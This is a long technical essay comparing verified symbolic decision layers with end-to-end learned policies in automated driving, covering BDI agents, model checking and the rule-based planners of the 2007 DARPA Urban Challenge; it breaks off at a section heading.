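# Whether end-to-end learned driving defeats the case for a separate symbolic decision layer

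## The symbolic decision layer, end-to-end driving, and what is in dispute

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle without a human driver. Many times a second, the software uses camera images and distance measurements to control the vehicle's movements. This involves decisions such as whether to stop at an amber light or wait for someone on a crossing. Engineers disagree about the form those decisions should take inside the software.

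Computer scientists who work on formal verification, which uses logic and mathematics to establish how a program can behave, have long argued for a symbolic decision layer. This is a separate component that makes high-level choices by applying explicit rules to named facts, such as "the light is red". Much of the driving industry instead trains end-to-end policies, which are neural networks that learn, as one system, to turn sensor input into a planned path or into steering and braking, with few or no hand-written rules. Whether good driving by such networks removes the reason for a symbolic layer depends on what the layer was meant to do.

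### One left turn in three designs

Suppose a car has to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. The light is green but there is no green arrow, so the car must give way to oncoming traffic (an "unprotected" turn), and a pedestrian has started to cross the road that the car will enter. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), engineers at Torc Robotics, call the unprotected left turn the most complex urban behaviour in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, their catalogue of 21 driving behaviours. The turn places demands on steering and speed control at the same time, and a failure in one can spread to the other.

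In the symbolic design, a small program sits above a conventional controller. Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, built such a program around Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code, under which a driver gives way to pedestrians who have started to cross the road the driver is turning into. The program is a BDI agent, meaning that its choices follow from explicit beliefs (stored facts), desires (goals) and intentions. At the junction, the agent runs an action named "watch", which reports whether a road user is present. If the agent believes one is, a plan adds the belief that the junction is busy and calls the action "wait". The agent watches again until the junction is clear, checks for a safe gap, and only then calls "enter".

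The source code therefore contains the word "wait", with its condition written beside it. The three researchers also applied model checking, in which a computer explores every possible run of a program to test a logical property. One property was □(enter → ¬B road_user), which means that whenever the agent enters, it does not believe that a road user is there. This property held, as did the other 11 they tested on the program, and each check took between six and ten seconds. Such checking is possible because the program is simple. The junction is a grid of nine positions, and the agent has no model of speed, trajectory or collision avoidance. The agent does not work out whether a gap is safe either, because the simulated environment supplies that judgement at random.

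A modular stack divides driving software into perception, prediction, planning and control, with defined interfaces between them. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), perception typically outputs objects as boxes with positions and velocities. A hand-written planner may well contain a mode called "waiting at junction". A learned planner replaces that code with a trained model that chooses the path from the processed description of the scene.

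Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a planner for the streets of Tartu in Estonia. Its input is the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects and the positions of the 200 nearest pieces of road. Every tenth of a second it outputs one of seven accelerations and one of thirteen steering angles. The car waits when the planner keeps choosing values that leave it at a standstill, as there is no separate output for waiting. The team did not reward giving way either. The planner learned by trial and error in a simulator, against copies of itself, with points for reaching waypoints and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and crossing red lights. It also earned 0.00025 points at each step for moving faster than 2.5 metres a second. A ten-second wait loses it 0.025 points, while hitting an oncoming car at 5 metres a second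 can lose it 1.5, and it learned to wait because of this difference.

The input does not label the pedestrian as a pedestrian, because the Tartu vehicle's perception software does not distinguish classes of object. An engineer can still read the object list afterwards and find out whether it contained someone on the crossing. The learned behaviour resembles giving way but is not dependable. After training the system with no penalty for passing stop lines, the team watched 117 recorded stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, it yielded but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

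An end-to-end policy takes in camera images, perhaps with lidar (laser distance measurements), the car's own speed and a route command such as "turn left". It usually outputs a short series of future positions, and the car stops if those positions bunch up before a crossing. *PIE* (2025) presents such a planner with pictures of test scenes. In one, the planned path halts for pedestrians at a complex intersection. In another, the car keeps its speed because the people crossing are not in its way. Both behaviours look correct, but the output in each case is a path. The decision is spread over the network's weights, with no separate mode or variable for "wait" that a reviewer could look up.

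Some recent work restores explicit decision labels. *DriveFoundry* (2026) pairs a scene of a night-time left turn, where a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, with a written explanation and two decision labels, "LEFT_TURN" for steering and "YIELD" for speed. A model trained on such pairs can output "YIELD", but the label is just another learned output, and the format does not ensure that the path agrees with it.

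### What "end-to-end" refers to

The term "end-to-end" has no settled meaning. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it "increasingly overloaded" in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

In its narrowest sense, "end-to-end" driving means going straight from pixels to steering. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces this approach to ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units that took a 30-by-32-pixel road image and a coarse laser image and output a turn curvature. Conditional imitation learning later added a high-level command as an input, because the same view of a junction can require different steering depending on the route. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites conditional imitation learning as an example of a design without an intermediate perception or prediction step.

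Other systems keep those steps inside one jointly trained network. UniAD (2023), the best-known example, contains detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, and the training signal from the planned path flows back through all of them. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls this family "modular end-to-end". Engineers can read the intermediate outputs to find perception errors, but the outputs are less helpful for understanding decisions. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training allows shortcuts, in which a model relies on the car's own speed or the route signal and underuses the camera images. Even when the outputs show a pedestrian, the car may have stopped for another reason.

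Companies also use "end-to-end" for such systems. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo takes the term to describe how a system is trained, without specifying its architecture. Waymo's own network has three modules.

The broadest use of "end-to-end" also includes a learned planner on top of separate perception. The survey by Guan and colleagues includes PlanT, a 2022 planner whose input is a list of objects and a route. The stricter usage requires training as one system from sensor input onward, so it classes PlanT and the Tartu planner as learned planners and not end-to-end policies. The stricter usage is more helpful in an argument about symbolic layers because a learned planner has an interface of named objects to which an engineer could attach a rule about pedestrians, while a camera-to-steering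 network has no such interface.

### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and the long tail

Claims that one design drives better than another rest on tests that differ in what they can detect. An open-loop test replays a recording, asks the system for a path, and measures the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver took. This is easy to run and repeat, but it can mislead badly at the left turn. If the recorded driver waited four seconds, a planner that would have waited six is marked wrong. A planner that averages between going and waiting would roll slowly towards the crossing, and may score tolerably. A network that merely continues the car's present speed will appear to give way whenever the recorded car is already standing still.

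In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's own actions change what happens next, so small errors can accumulate until the car is in a position that the training data hardly covered. This never happens in a replay. Non-reactive tests, such as the benchmark NAVSIM, fall between closed-loop tests and replays because they use real sensor recordings but do not let other road users respond.

Closed-loop results also need care because they depend on the simulator. On one benchmark in the CARLA simulator, Sisask and colleagues obtained a driving score of 29 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow, the larger system they were trying to reproduce, although the two had broadly similar numbers of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians. Red lights account for part of the gap. Of 110 red-light violations the team inspected, about 84% arose because CARLA and the training simulator define running a red light differently.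 In the rest, the car went around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which was possible because the simulated line spanned only the car's own lane. A hand-written rule against crossing the line on red would also have allowed this.

A further difficulty is the long tail, the many rare situations that together make up much of the remaining risk. Understanding AI gives the example of a police officer directing traffic around a crashed vehicle. Average performance on ordinary routes is little evidence of how a system handles such cases. Guan and colleagues cite the Fail2Drive benchmark, on which strong models perform much worse in altered scenes, a drop that their aggregate scores hide. The long tail is also a problem for people writing rules. Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, quote a UK Law Commission document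 on automated vehicles, according to which it is "impossible to predict all future scenarios in advance".

### Three claims for a symbolic layer

The case for a symbolic layer contains three claims, and each would fall to different evidence.

The separation claim is that engineers can isolate a vehicle's safety-relevant choices in a separate component. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) give the standard version in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, where an agent makes the discrete choices and continuous control carries them out. In this account, the agent rarely needs exact sensor values because the control software can signal when a quantity has passed a threshold. Verification practice still follows this division. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) assigns different techniques to decision-making components and to low-level control.

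To defeat the separation claim, a critic would have to show that the safety of the turn does not come down to a choice among a few named options. Guan and colleagues note that a vehicle at an unprotected turn may wait, creep or proceed depending on subtle cues. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a planner that makes small probing movements to find out whether an oncoming driver will yield. In 20 simulated attempts at the left turn, the planner had no collisions and one deadlock, the lowest rates among the methods compared. If the safety of the manoeuvre depends on how far and how fast the car creeps, a layer that chooses between "wait" and "enter" governs only part of it. The absence of such a layer from an end-to-end network does not count against the separation claim, which concerns what engineers can build.

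The performance claim is that a vehicle with a symbolic decision layer drives well enough. Closed-loop tests or road data could refute it by showing that vehicles with explicit decision rules crash more, or block traffic too often to be usable. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said that the company abandoned its explicit, modular approach because "codifying human values was really difficult". This developer's account is some evidence against the claim, but it is not a controlled comparison.

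The assurance claim is that a symbolic layer lets developers produce stronger evidence than they could get any other way. Fisher, Dennis and Webster contrast agents that have explicit reasons for their choices with neural networks whose reasons are "often quite opaque". The claim fails if developers can produce equally strong evidence about a learned policy, by verifying the network or by checking its outputs while it runs, or if the agent's evidence is weaker than it looks. As Fisher, Dennis and Webster say themselves, the guarantee covers what the agent chooses given its beliefs. If perception misses a pedestrian, the agent enters the junction and the property that Alves and colleagues checked still holds. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) adds that most such work has concerned relatively simple decisions in well-understood systems.

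Better average driving by a learned policy is evidence about the performance claim, but it does not refute the other two. Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, a rate measured for a whole driving system in one simulator. The model checker's result covers every run of a very small program in a very small world. Driving more simulated kilometres would not establish what the learned system does in every possible run, or show whether anyone could have isolated the decision to wait. Still, a large enough gap in crash rates would make it hard to defend the worse driver on the ground that its decisions are easier to check.

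### Four positions

- A symbolic agent decides, with trained components confined to tasks such as perception and control; Fisher, Dennis and their collaborators in the verification of autonomous systems hold this position.
- A learned policy decides, and developers rely on data, training and testing for its safety, which is how Tesla and the British company Wayve publicly present their approach.
- A learned policy decides under explicit checks, a position common among researchers who build shields, components that block or replace an action when it would break a formal safety condition.
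- A learned policy decides and its developers verify the network itself, which is the programme of researchers who try to prove properties of trained networks.

Wayve may be closer to the third position than its publicity suggests. Its own architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes combining the techniques in one vehicle by verifying both decision-making and AI-based components and also enforcing safety claims. The disagreement is over which of these the safety argument must rely on when a car with a pedestrian in front of it must not turn.

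## The case for a verified symbolic agent that makes the decisions

The positions, speeds and steering angles of a car and the vehicles around it vary continuously, so a computer cannot check every situation the control software might meet. At a junction, however, the car can only enter or wait. Fisher, Dennis and Webster base their argument in *Verifying autonomous systems* on this difference, because a computer can follow every path through a program that moves between a limited number of discrete states.

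The three researchers therefore propose different evidence for different parts of the machine. Engineers test the hardware in the real world. They analyse the continuous control mathematically and test it in simulation, and they formally verify the agent that makes the high-level choices. After making a choice, the agent monitors the result and intervenes again only if a new situation arises, a new decision is needed or the control software behaves irregularly.

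An older approach puts everything into one model called a hybrid automaton, which is a set of modes, such as "following" and "braking", each with equations for how speed and position change in that mode. To verify the model, a tool calculates which speeds and positions the system can reach in every mode. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) explains why the team moved away from this approach. The values a system can reach in one mode depend on the values it had on entering, so an engineer usually cannot check the decision-making modes alone. The tools also scale poorly as the decision logic grows. Separating the agent avoids both problems, but the verifier then has to assume how the control system behaves. The team accepts this because engineers often trust the control system already and want to know whether the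 software decides as a human operator would.

### The agent, its language and its model checker

The agents in this work are BDI agents, like the one that Alves, Dennis and Fisher wrote for Rule 170. They are written in Gwendolen, a language that Dennis helped design for agents meant to be verified. A Gwendolen program consists mainly of initial beliefs and plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. *Verifying autonomous systems* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to eat. If the agent believes that it has money and no food, its plan is to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and add the belief that it has eaten.

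In each cycle, the agent adds beliefs from perception, processes any messages, selects an intention (a stack of steps it has committed to) and executes the next step. A reviewer can therefore trace an action back to a plan, and the plan to the beliefs that met its condition.

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is the model checker for these programs. Gwendolen runs on top of Java, and AJPF extends an existing tool that executes a Java program and returns to each branching point to follow the other branches. AJPF adds a notation for properties of the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions, and it tests the chosen property on every run. If the property fails, AJPF returns the run on which it failed. Because AJPF executes the actual program, nobody has to prove that a simplified model matches the code. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this is typically much slower than ordinary model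 checking.

The verifiers first read the agent's program to find which perceptions could affect it. They then write an environment that supplies or withholds each perception at random, and AJPF follows both possibilities every time. The result covers all combinations of incoming perceptions, including some that real sensors would never produce, so the verifiers do not need a realistic simulation of the world.

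One example in the 2013 article is a robot that searches collapsed buildings. The verifiers showed that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot may still be wrong, since someone may be under the rubble where its sensors cannot detect them.

The method has also found faults. In another example, a satellite has to return to its path after a leaking fuel line pushes it away. If a message ordered the satellite to a different position during the recovery, the agent could try to move to two places at once. The researchers discovered this when a property they expected to hold did not.

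### What the checker proves

Verification traditionally tries to show that nothing bad ever happens. In logical notation this is □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not". Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". The agent must always believe that nothing bad is happening. *Verifying autonomous systems* gives a corresponding requirement for what the agent sets out to do:

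B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Here φ is anything the agent might try to achieve, ◊ means "at some future moment" and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. For example, a driving agent that believes a turn will end in a collision does not intend to turn.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for verifying choices rather than outcomes. The first is that nobody can model the real world exactly, so nobody can say for certain what an action will lead to. The second is that people already judge one another this way. We regard drivers as safe if they take account of all the available information and competently make the safest choice.

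Their example closest to driving is an unmanned aircraft. They translated three of the Rules of the Air, the British regulations for pilots, into formulas and used AJPF to verify that their agent satisfied each one.

- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right. The formula is □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)).
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. The formula is □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)), where ∧ means "and".
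- An aircraft does not taxi without permission. The formula is □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven).

The formulas do not match the rules exactly. The second rules out a right turn, while the regulation requires a left one. The first two also conflict. If another aircraft approaches head-on while the agent is turning near an aerodrome, and the agent has no instruction to the contrary, one formula requires the belief that it is heading right and the other forbids it. A single program can satisfy both only if it never holds the beliefs that trigger them at the same time, for example because it stops treating a turn as navigation once it begins to avoid the other aircraft. Fisher, Dennis and Webster mention finding such inconsistencies in the rules themselves as a benefit of verification.

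They also see a use for such proofs in certification. A safety case for a conventional aircraft usually just assumes that a pilot with the right information will act safely. An engineer can inspect an agent's intentions, so a proof can replace that assumption.

### A junction agent with sixteen cases

A small example shows how this works on a road. Suppose a car is waiting to enter a junction, and its agent can hold four beliefs: the light is red, a pedestrian is ahead, there is a safe gap in the traffic, and an ambulance is behind. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2016), in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, describe the states of a simplified agent of this type as all the possible subsets of its beliefs. Four beliefs that the agent either holds or lacks give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases. A programmer might write these rules:

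1. If the light is red, wait.
2. If a pedestrian is ahead, wait.
3. If there is no safe gap, wait.
4. If an ambulance is behind, no pedestrian is ahead and there is a safe gap, enter, to clear the way.
5. If the light is not red, no pedestrian is ahead and there is a safe gap, enter.

The table sorts the 16 cases by what the rules require.

| Red light | Pedestrian ahead | Safe gap | Ambulance behind | Cases | Required action |
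|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Either | 2 | Enter |
| No | No | No | Either | 2 | Wait |
| No | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Wait |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | Rule 1: wait. Rule 4: enter |
| Yes | Any other combination | | | 7 | Wait |

The programmer remembered pedestrians and traffic when writing the ambulance rule and forgot the light. To find the mistake with a model checker, a verifier would state both rules as properties:

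□(B red_light ⇒ ¬I enter)

□((B ambulance ∧ ¬B pedestrian ∧ B safe_gap) ⇒ I enter)

If the program tries its rules from the top, rule 1 takes effect first, the car waits, and only the second property fails. If the programmer moves rule 4 to the top, only the first property fails. No order satisfies both, because there is a case where the first property forbids the intention to enter and the second requires it. A verifier who had specified only the red-light property and tested the program in its original order would have seen it pass and missed the conflict.

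The checker can find the conflict, but a person has to decide which rule gives way. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) offer a principle for this in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They analysed all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. They labelled an action "must" if the law requires it and "should" if it is only advised. They regard the choice between a conflicting "must" and "should" as straightforward.

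Suppose that stopping at a red light is a "must" and making way for an ambulance is a "should". The programmer then adds "and the light is not red" to rule 4 and to the second property. Now the agent enters in two cases, waits in 14, and satisfies both properties in all 16. But rule 4 no longer has any effect, because rule 5 already makes the car enter in the only case that rule 4 still covers. A designer who wants the car to make way for the ambulance at a red light has to add a third action, such as pulling towards the kerb behind the stop line, and run the check again.

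Real traffic rules contain many such conflicts. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit hierarchy in the Highway Code, in which a police officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Their program does not model this hierarchy or check for conflicts, although they think checking would be practical because there are few "must" rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes techniques for finding and resolving conflicts between traffic rules, and mentions the green arrow that some countries use for turning traffic. "Should" rules are also harder to express in logic than "must" rules. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) points out that most of them describe how a good driver behaves, in terms that people can handle but software may not.

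Each added belief doubles the number of cases. In one test by Collenette and colleagues, a car approaching a red light sends 15 beliefs to the rule program. If each could be present or absent independently, there would be 32,768 cases, which is little work for a computer. Thirty independent beliefs would make more than a billion. A running agent also has intentions and a history of events, so a model checker has to explore more than the combinations of beliefs.

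The published driving examples are small. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) verified an agent driving a simulated taxi, which moves in four directions on a square grid with fixed obstacles. One property required the agent, when a crash was unavoidable, to choose the obstacle that would damage the car least. The team emphasised that they aimed to verify the agent's plans, not to evaluate a real application.

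### When a belief is false

Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian who has stepped into the road. The light is green and there is a gap in the traffic. The perception software detects no pedestrian, so the agent's only belief is that there is a safe gap. Rule 5 applies, and the car enters and hits the pedestrian.

The proof still holds, as it would for the Rule 170 agent, because the agent never believed there was a pedestrian. Its combination of beliefs is one of the 16 cases in the table, and "enter" is the correct result for that case. Checking the agent further would not have prevented the crash.

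A belief can also be false because of a design mistake. Dennis and colleagues put an "abstraction engine" between the sensors and the agent to turn measurements into beliefs. Suppose the engine reports a safe gap whenever the nearest oncoming car is more than three seconds away, but the turn takes five seconds. A car 60 metres away travelling at 15 metres a second will arrive in four. The agent believes the gap is safe, enters, and again satisfies every property. Judging a gap also involves a good deal of geometry. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, note that the few earlier attempts to formalise traffic rules for automated vehicles captured timing but left out space. They extended a spatial logic to formalise three of the UK junction rules.

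Careful wording of the rules can prevent some of these accidents. Rule 5 lets the car enter when the agent does not believe the light is red, which is also the case when low sun blinds the camera. If the rule required a belief that the light is green, the car would wait. Similarly requiring a belief that the crossing is empty would help with the pedestrian only if the perception software could tell an empty crossing from one it could not see.

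Fisher, Dennis and Webster anticipate the objection about false beliefs and reply that people care about the difference between accidental and deliberate danger. An agent whose beliefs were not accurate enough is "innocent", while one that knew of the danger and went ahead is not. Verification can rule out agents that knowingly choose danger. They separate the question of whether an autonomous system makes only correct choices given its beliefs from the question of how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their article deals with the first and leaves the second to other techniques.

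Logic can join the two answers. The AJPF notation has an operator P for facts that are true in the environment in which the agent runs, so a verifier can reason as follows:

- □(P pedestrian ⇒ B pedestrian): whenever there is a pedestrian, the agent believes so.
- □(B pedestrian ⇒ ¬I enter): whenever the agent believes so, it does not intend to enter.
- Therefore □(P pedestrian ⇒ ¬I enter): whenever there is a pedestrian, the agent does not intend to enter.

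AJPF can establish the second line. The first is about cameras, weather and perception software, and engineers can usually support it only with error rates. If the software misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the first line is false, and the third no longer follows.

The reply is right about what the proof means, and the distinction between a bad choice and a false belief is useful after a crash, when a record of the agent's beliefs shows whether to correct the rules or the perception software. *Verifying autonomous systems* further claims that the most crucial thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. That is harder to accept, because a pedestrian's injuries are the same when the agent acts on a false belief. The larger the share of crashes that begin with a false belief, the less harm the proof prevents.

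Yes/no beliefs also don't represent uncertainty, which Fisher, Dennis and Webster name as the most important direction for future work. They would like to verify that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options. Izzo and colleagues took a step in this direction by proving that their simplified agent can be modelled as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A probabilistic model checker can then estimate how often a plan fails. The theorem assumes a known probability distribution for the sensor readings, and obtaining a realistic one is the same problem as measuring the accuracy of perception.

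### Rules, principles and learned components

The repair to the ambulance rule assumed that a car should never pass a red light. Some people would want it to creep forward if that saved a life. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, provide a place for such decisions by dividing the system into three layers:

- The reactions layer controls the vehicle through fast feedback from its surroundings, as an autopilot does.
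- The rules layer holds explicit rules for normal situations, such as the rules of the road.
- The principles layer decides what to do in situations that the rules did not anticipate, including whether to break a rule.

In the 2013 design, one agent makes all the high-level choices. The 2020 framework separates following a rule from deciding to set one aside, so that engineers can examine each. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues give the example of driving on the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle. The law may still forbid setting a rule aside. They note that drivers in Germany could not exceed the speed limit even to save a life. They found few methods for verifying the principles layer, which makes these decisions, and knew of no proposals for testing it.

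One of their sample principles for cars, which concerns false beliefs, is that the vehicle should slow down if it has low confidence in its perceptions. In the junction example, low confidence would be a fifth belief, giving 32 cases. The principle would help whenever the perception software detected that its view was poor, but not when the software missed a pedestrian while reporting high confidence.

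In 2020, they wrote that the "driverless" cars of the time essentially had only the reactions layer, with a human driver responsible for the rules and for anything unexpected. They expected fully autonomous cars to need all three layers. They also considered home-care robots that learn new behaviours after deployment. Someone has to check each new behaviour against the regulations, either offline, which puts the robot out of service for a time, or while it runs, which requires fast checking techniques.

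Fisher's slides for a September 2021 workshop, also titled *Verifying autonomous systems*, were more direct about learned components. He recommended machine learning for pattern recognition and adaptation, and symbolic agents for decision-making and explanation. He criticised evidence from probabilistic models of the environment, arguing that all such models are wrong by an unknown amount. With complex feedback controllers such as deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, small errors in the model can have huge effects, so he called the resulting evidence weak. This criticism applies to policies trained in simulators, but much of it also applies to his own design. If engineers use a simulator to estimate how often the perception software misses a pedestrian, that estimate also depends on a model of the environment.

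Fisher also objected to letting an autonomous system act without restriction and using a runtime monitor to flag anything bad, a practice he considered "far too popular". One reason, given in the 2020 framework, is that some violations are unacceptable even if a monitor detects them. This objection is strongest against a monitor that only reports violations. Rejecting a component that blocks actions in advance would take a separate argument. The slides say that monitoring is not always the solution, which does not rule out such a component.

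In their 2023 textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish adaptive from autonomous behaviour. An adaptive system adjusts quickly to its surroundings, like a legged robot that shortens its steps on ice. An autonomous system may also act on goals that its immediate surroundings do not determine. They classify driving within a lane and avoiding obstacles as essentially adaptive, and give route choice as an example of a high-level decision. Under this distinction, a learned controller would do much of the driving. The distinction does not settle which component should decide at a junction, where waiting for a pedestrian involves both avoiding an obstacle and obeying a rule.

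Others have kept the same division of labour. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a BDI agent makes executive decisions, such as choosing the next waypoint, and neural networks do narrower jobs, such as classifying images. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, gives three reasons for bringing learning into the agent itself: its environments are becoming more complex, it has to decide faster, and machine learning lets it make decisions that nobody programmed explicitly. The last of these makes verification harder, because AJPF relies on a program whose plans and conditions someone has written down.

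The rule program by Collenette and colleagues requires less of the rest of the car. It advises the car, which keeps the final decision. The car sends its beliefs and intentions, and the program returns a list of actions marked "must" or "should". In their test, this took about a millisecond. The car can have any internal design, including deep neural networks, as long as it can truthfully state its beliefs and intentions in the program's vocabulary. Extra software might produce these statements from a learned planner's object list, but the developers of a camera-to-steering network would have to add an output for them.

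Collenette and colleagues tested the adviser with simple simulated cars, each in three situations: a traffic light, overtaking, and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One car obeyed all the advice. Another, which they called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "must" actions. It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. They judged that it would fail a driving test even though its driving was, strictly speaking, legal. A verifier could prove that this car never ignores a "must" even though it cuts across oncoming traffic.

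## Hand-written driving behaviour, from the 2007 Urban Challenge to the first robotaxis

The junction agents that Alves, Fernandes and their colleagues verified drove on small simulated grids, but hand-written decision rules had controlled full-size cars in traffic years earlier. On 3 November 2007, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the Urban Challenge on a former air base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless cars shared the streets with about 50 human-driven vehicles and had to obey California's traffic rules. Six finished the 85-kilometre course, three of them without human intervention.

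Boss, from Carnegie Mellon University, won the 2007 Urban Challenge, and Stanford's Junior came second, about 19 minutes behind. Both relied on a behaviour state machine, hand-written code that switches a vehicle between named modes. Other teams used the same design. *Situational reasoning for road driving in an urban environment* (2008) describes a state machine that determined which traffic rules applied to Alice, Caltech's entry. In *Hybrid State System Development for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Urban Scenarios*, Kurt and Özgüner put a state machine above the continuous controller of a car at Ohio State University. Fisher, Dennis and Webster also recommend this division.

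### Boss

*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes three planning layers. The mission planner compares routes to the next checkpoint. The behavioural layer decides when to change lanes, whose turn it is at a junction and what to do if the car gets stuck. The motion planner turns each decision into a path.

The behavioural layer passes the motion planner a goal. In a car park, this is a position and a heading. On a road, it is a point in a lane, with a maximum speed, and the planner generates several trajectories that end at different distances to the left and right of the lane's centre. It scores them on smoothness, distance from obstacles and distance from the centre line, and the car follows the best one.

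At a junction with stop signs, Boss's software draws a small polygon around each stop line, reaching three metres back along the lane, and records when a front bumper first enters it. Boss goes when it has the earliest arrival time. When two cars arrive almost together, the software adjusts the times by about half a second to favour the one on the right.

To cross moving traffic, Boss compares two times for each lane that it has to cross:

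T_required = T_action + T_delay + T_spacing

T_arrival = d_crash / v_obstacle

T_action is the time Boss needs to cross from a standstill, T_delay is the longest delay in its system, and T_spacing is a minimum gap between vehicles. d_crash is the distance from the oncoming car to the point where the paths meet, and v_obstacle is the car's measured speed plus one standard deviation, to allow for measurement error. Boss may go once T_arrival has exceeded T_required in every such lane for a full second.

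If the turn takes five seconds, the delay is half a second and the spacing is one second, Boss needs 6.5 seconds. A car 60 metres away travelling at 15 metres a second will arrive in four seconds, so Boss waits. The fixed three-second threshold in the earlier example of a faulty abstraction engine would have let Boss go. The safety of Boss's turn depends largely on this arithmetic, whereas the Rule 170 agent did not judge gaps itself.

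The layer also has rules for getting unstuck. If the motion planner reports a failure, or the car advances less than 10 metres in 90 seconds, the software raises a "recovery level" and sets a new goal. Higher levels allow riskier manoeuvres. The team named the procedures as follows:

- **Shimmy**, for a blocked lane, tries goals 20, 30 and 40 metres ahead, then one 10 metres behind to get a different view, then the forward goals again with small changes. If these fail and there is an opposing lane, Boss makes a U-turn. On a one-way road, the goals move further ahead and the car no longer has to stay near its lane.
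- **Jimmy**, for a blocked junction, lets the planner use the whole junction, then tries other routes, then sets goals off the road.
- **Shake**, for car parks, tries a triangular pattern of positions facing the original goal.
- **Bake** takes over when the others run out, and sets distant goals with no lane constraints.
- **Wiggle** picks a random nearby goal if the car has moved less than a metre in five minutes.

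In Boss, a count of failed attempts therefore made the decision that Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues later gave to their principles layer.

Boss's recovery code often compensated for perception errors. In one qualifying run, the software recorded a dust cloud as an obstacle, and the car turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute until it had moved enough to detect that the space was empty. In another run, a bug in the recovery code put the new goal about 30 metres behind Boss, which was reversing towards it when officials paused the car.

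### Junior

Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008), in *Junior*, list 13 states:

| Purpose | States |
|---|---|
| Starting and finishing | Locate vehicle; mission complete |
| Ordinary driving | Forward drive; parking navigate |
| Junctions | Stop sign wait; cross intersection; stop for cheaters (another car goes out of turn) |
| Blocked roads | Cross divider; U-turn stop; U-turn drive |
| Exceptions | Bad RNDF (the road does not match the digital map); traffic jam; escape |

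Timers trigger most of Junior's moves into exception states. If something blocks the lane, Junior waits, then considers crossing into the opposite lane once oncoming traffic has passed. If that lane is blocked too, it makes a U-turn, marks the blockage on its map and plans a new route. In the "traffic jam" state, a general-purpose planner looks for any path to a point 20 metres further along the route and may disregard certain traffic rules. In the "escape" state, the planner can aim for a point on any road. Nearly every state has a transition to these two, and as a last resort Junior stops obeying traffic rules altogether.

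On a dirt road during the race, the robot in front of Junior stopped for a long time. Junior evaluated "cross divider" and then switched to "bad RNDF", but there was too little space for either, and it kept repositioning itself until the other vehicles moved.

At junctions, Junior marked a stretch of road as busy when a test on the speed and distance of approaching vehicles passed a threshold. The team lowered these thresholds because Junior had been too cautious in the qualifying event. In the race, Junior turned left in front of a robot travelling at 20 miles an hour, so closely that officials following in a car paused the other robot. DARPA judged the turn legal. Junior had detected the vehicle and applied its rule correctly, but the threshold was wrong for that speed.

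### The collision between Skynet and Talos

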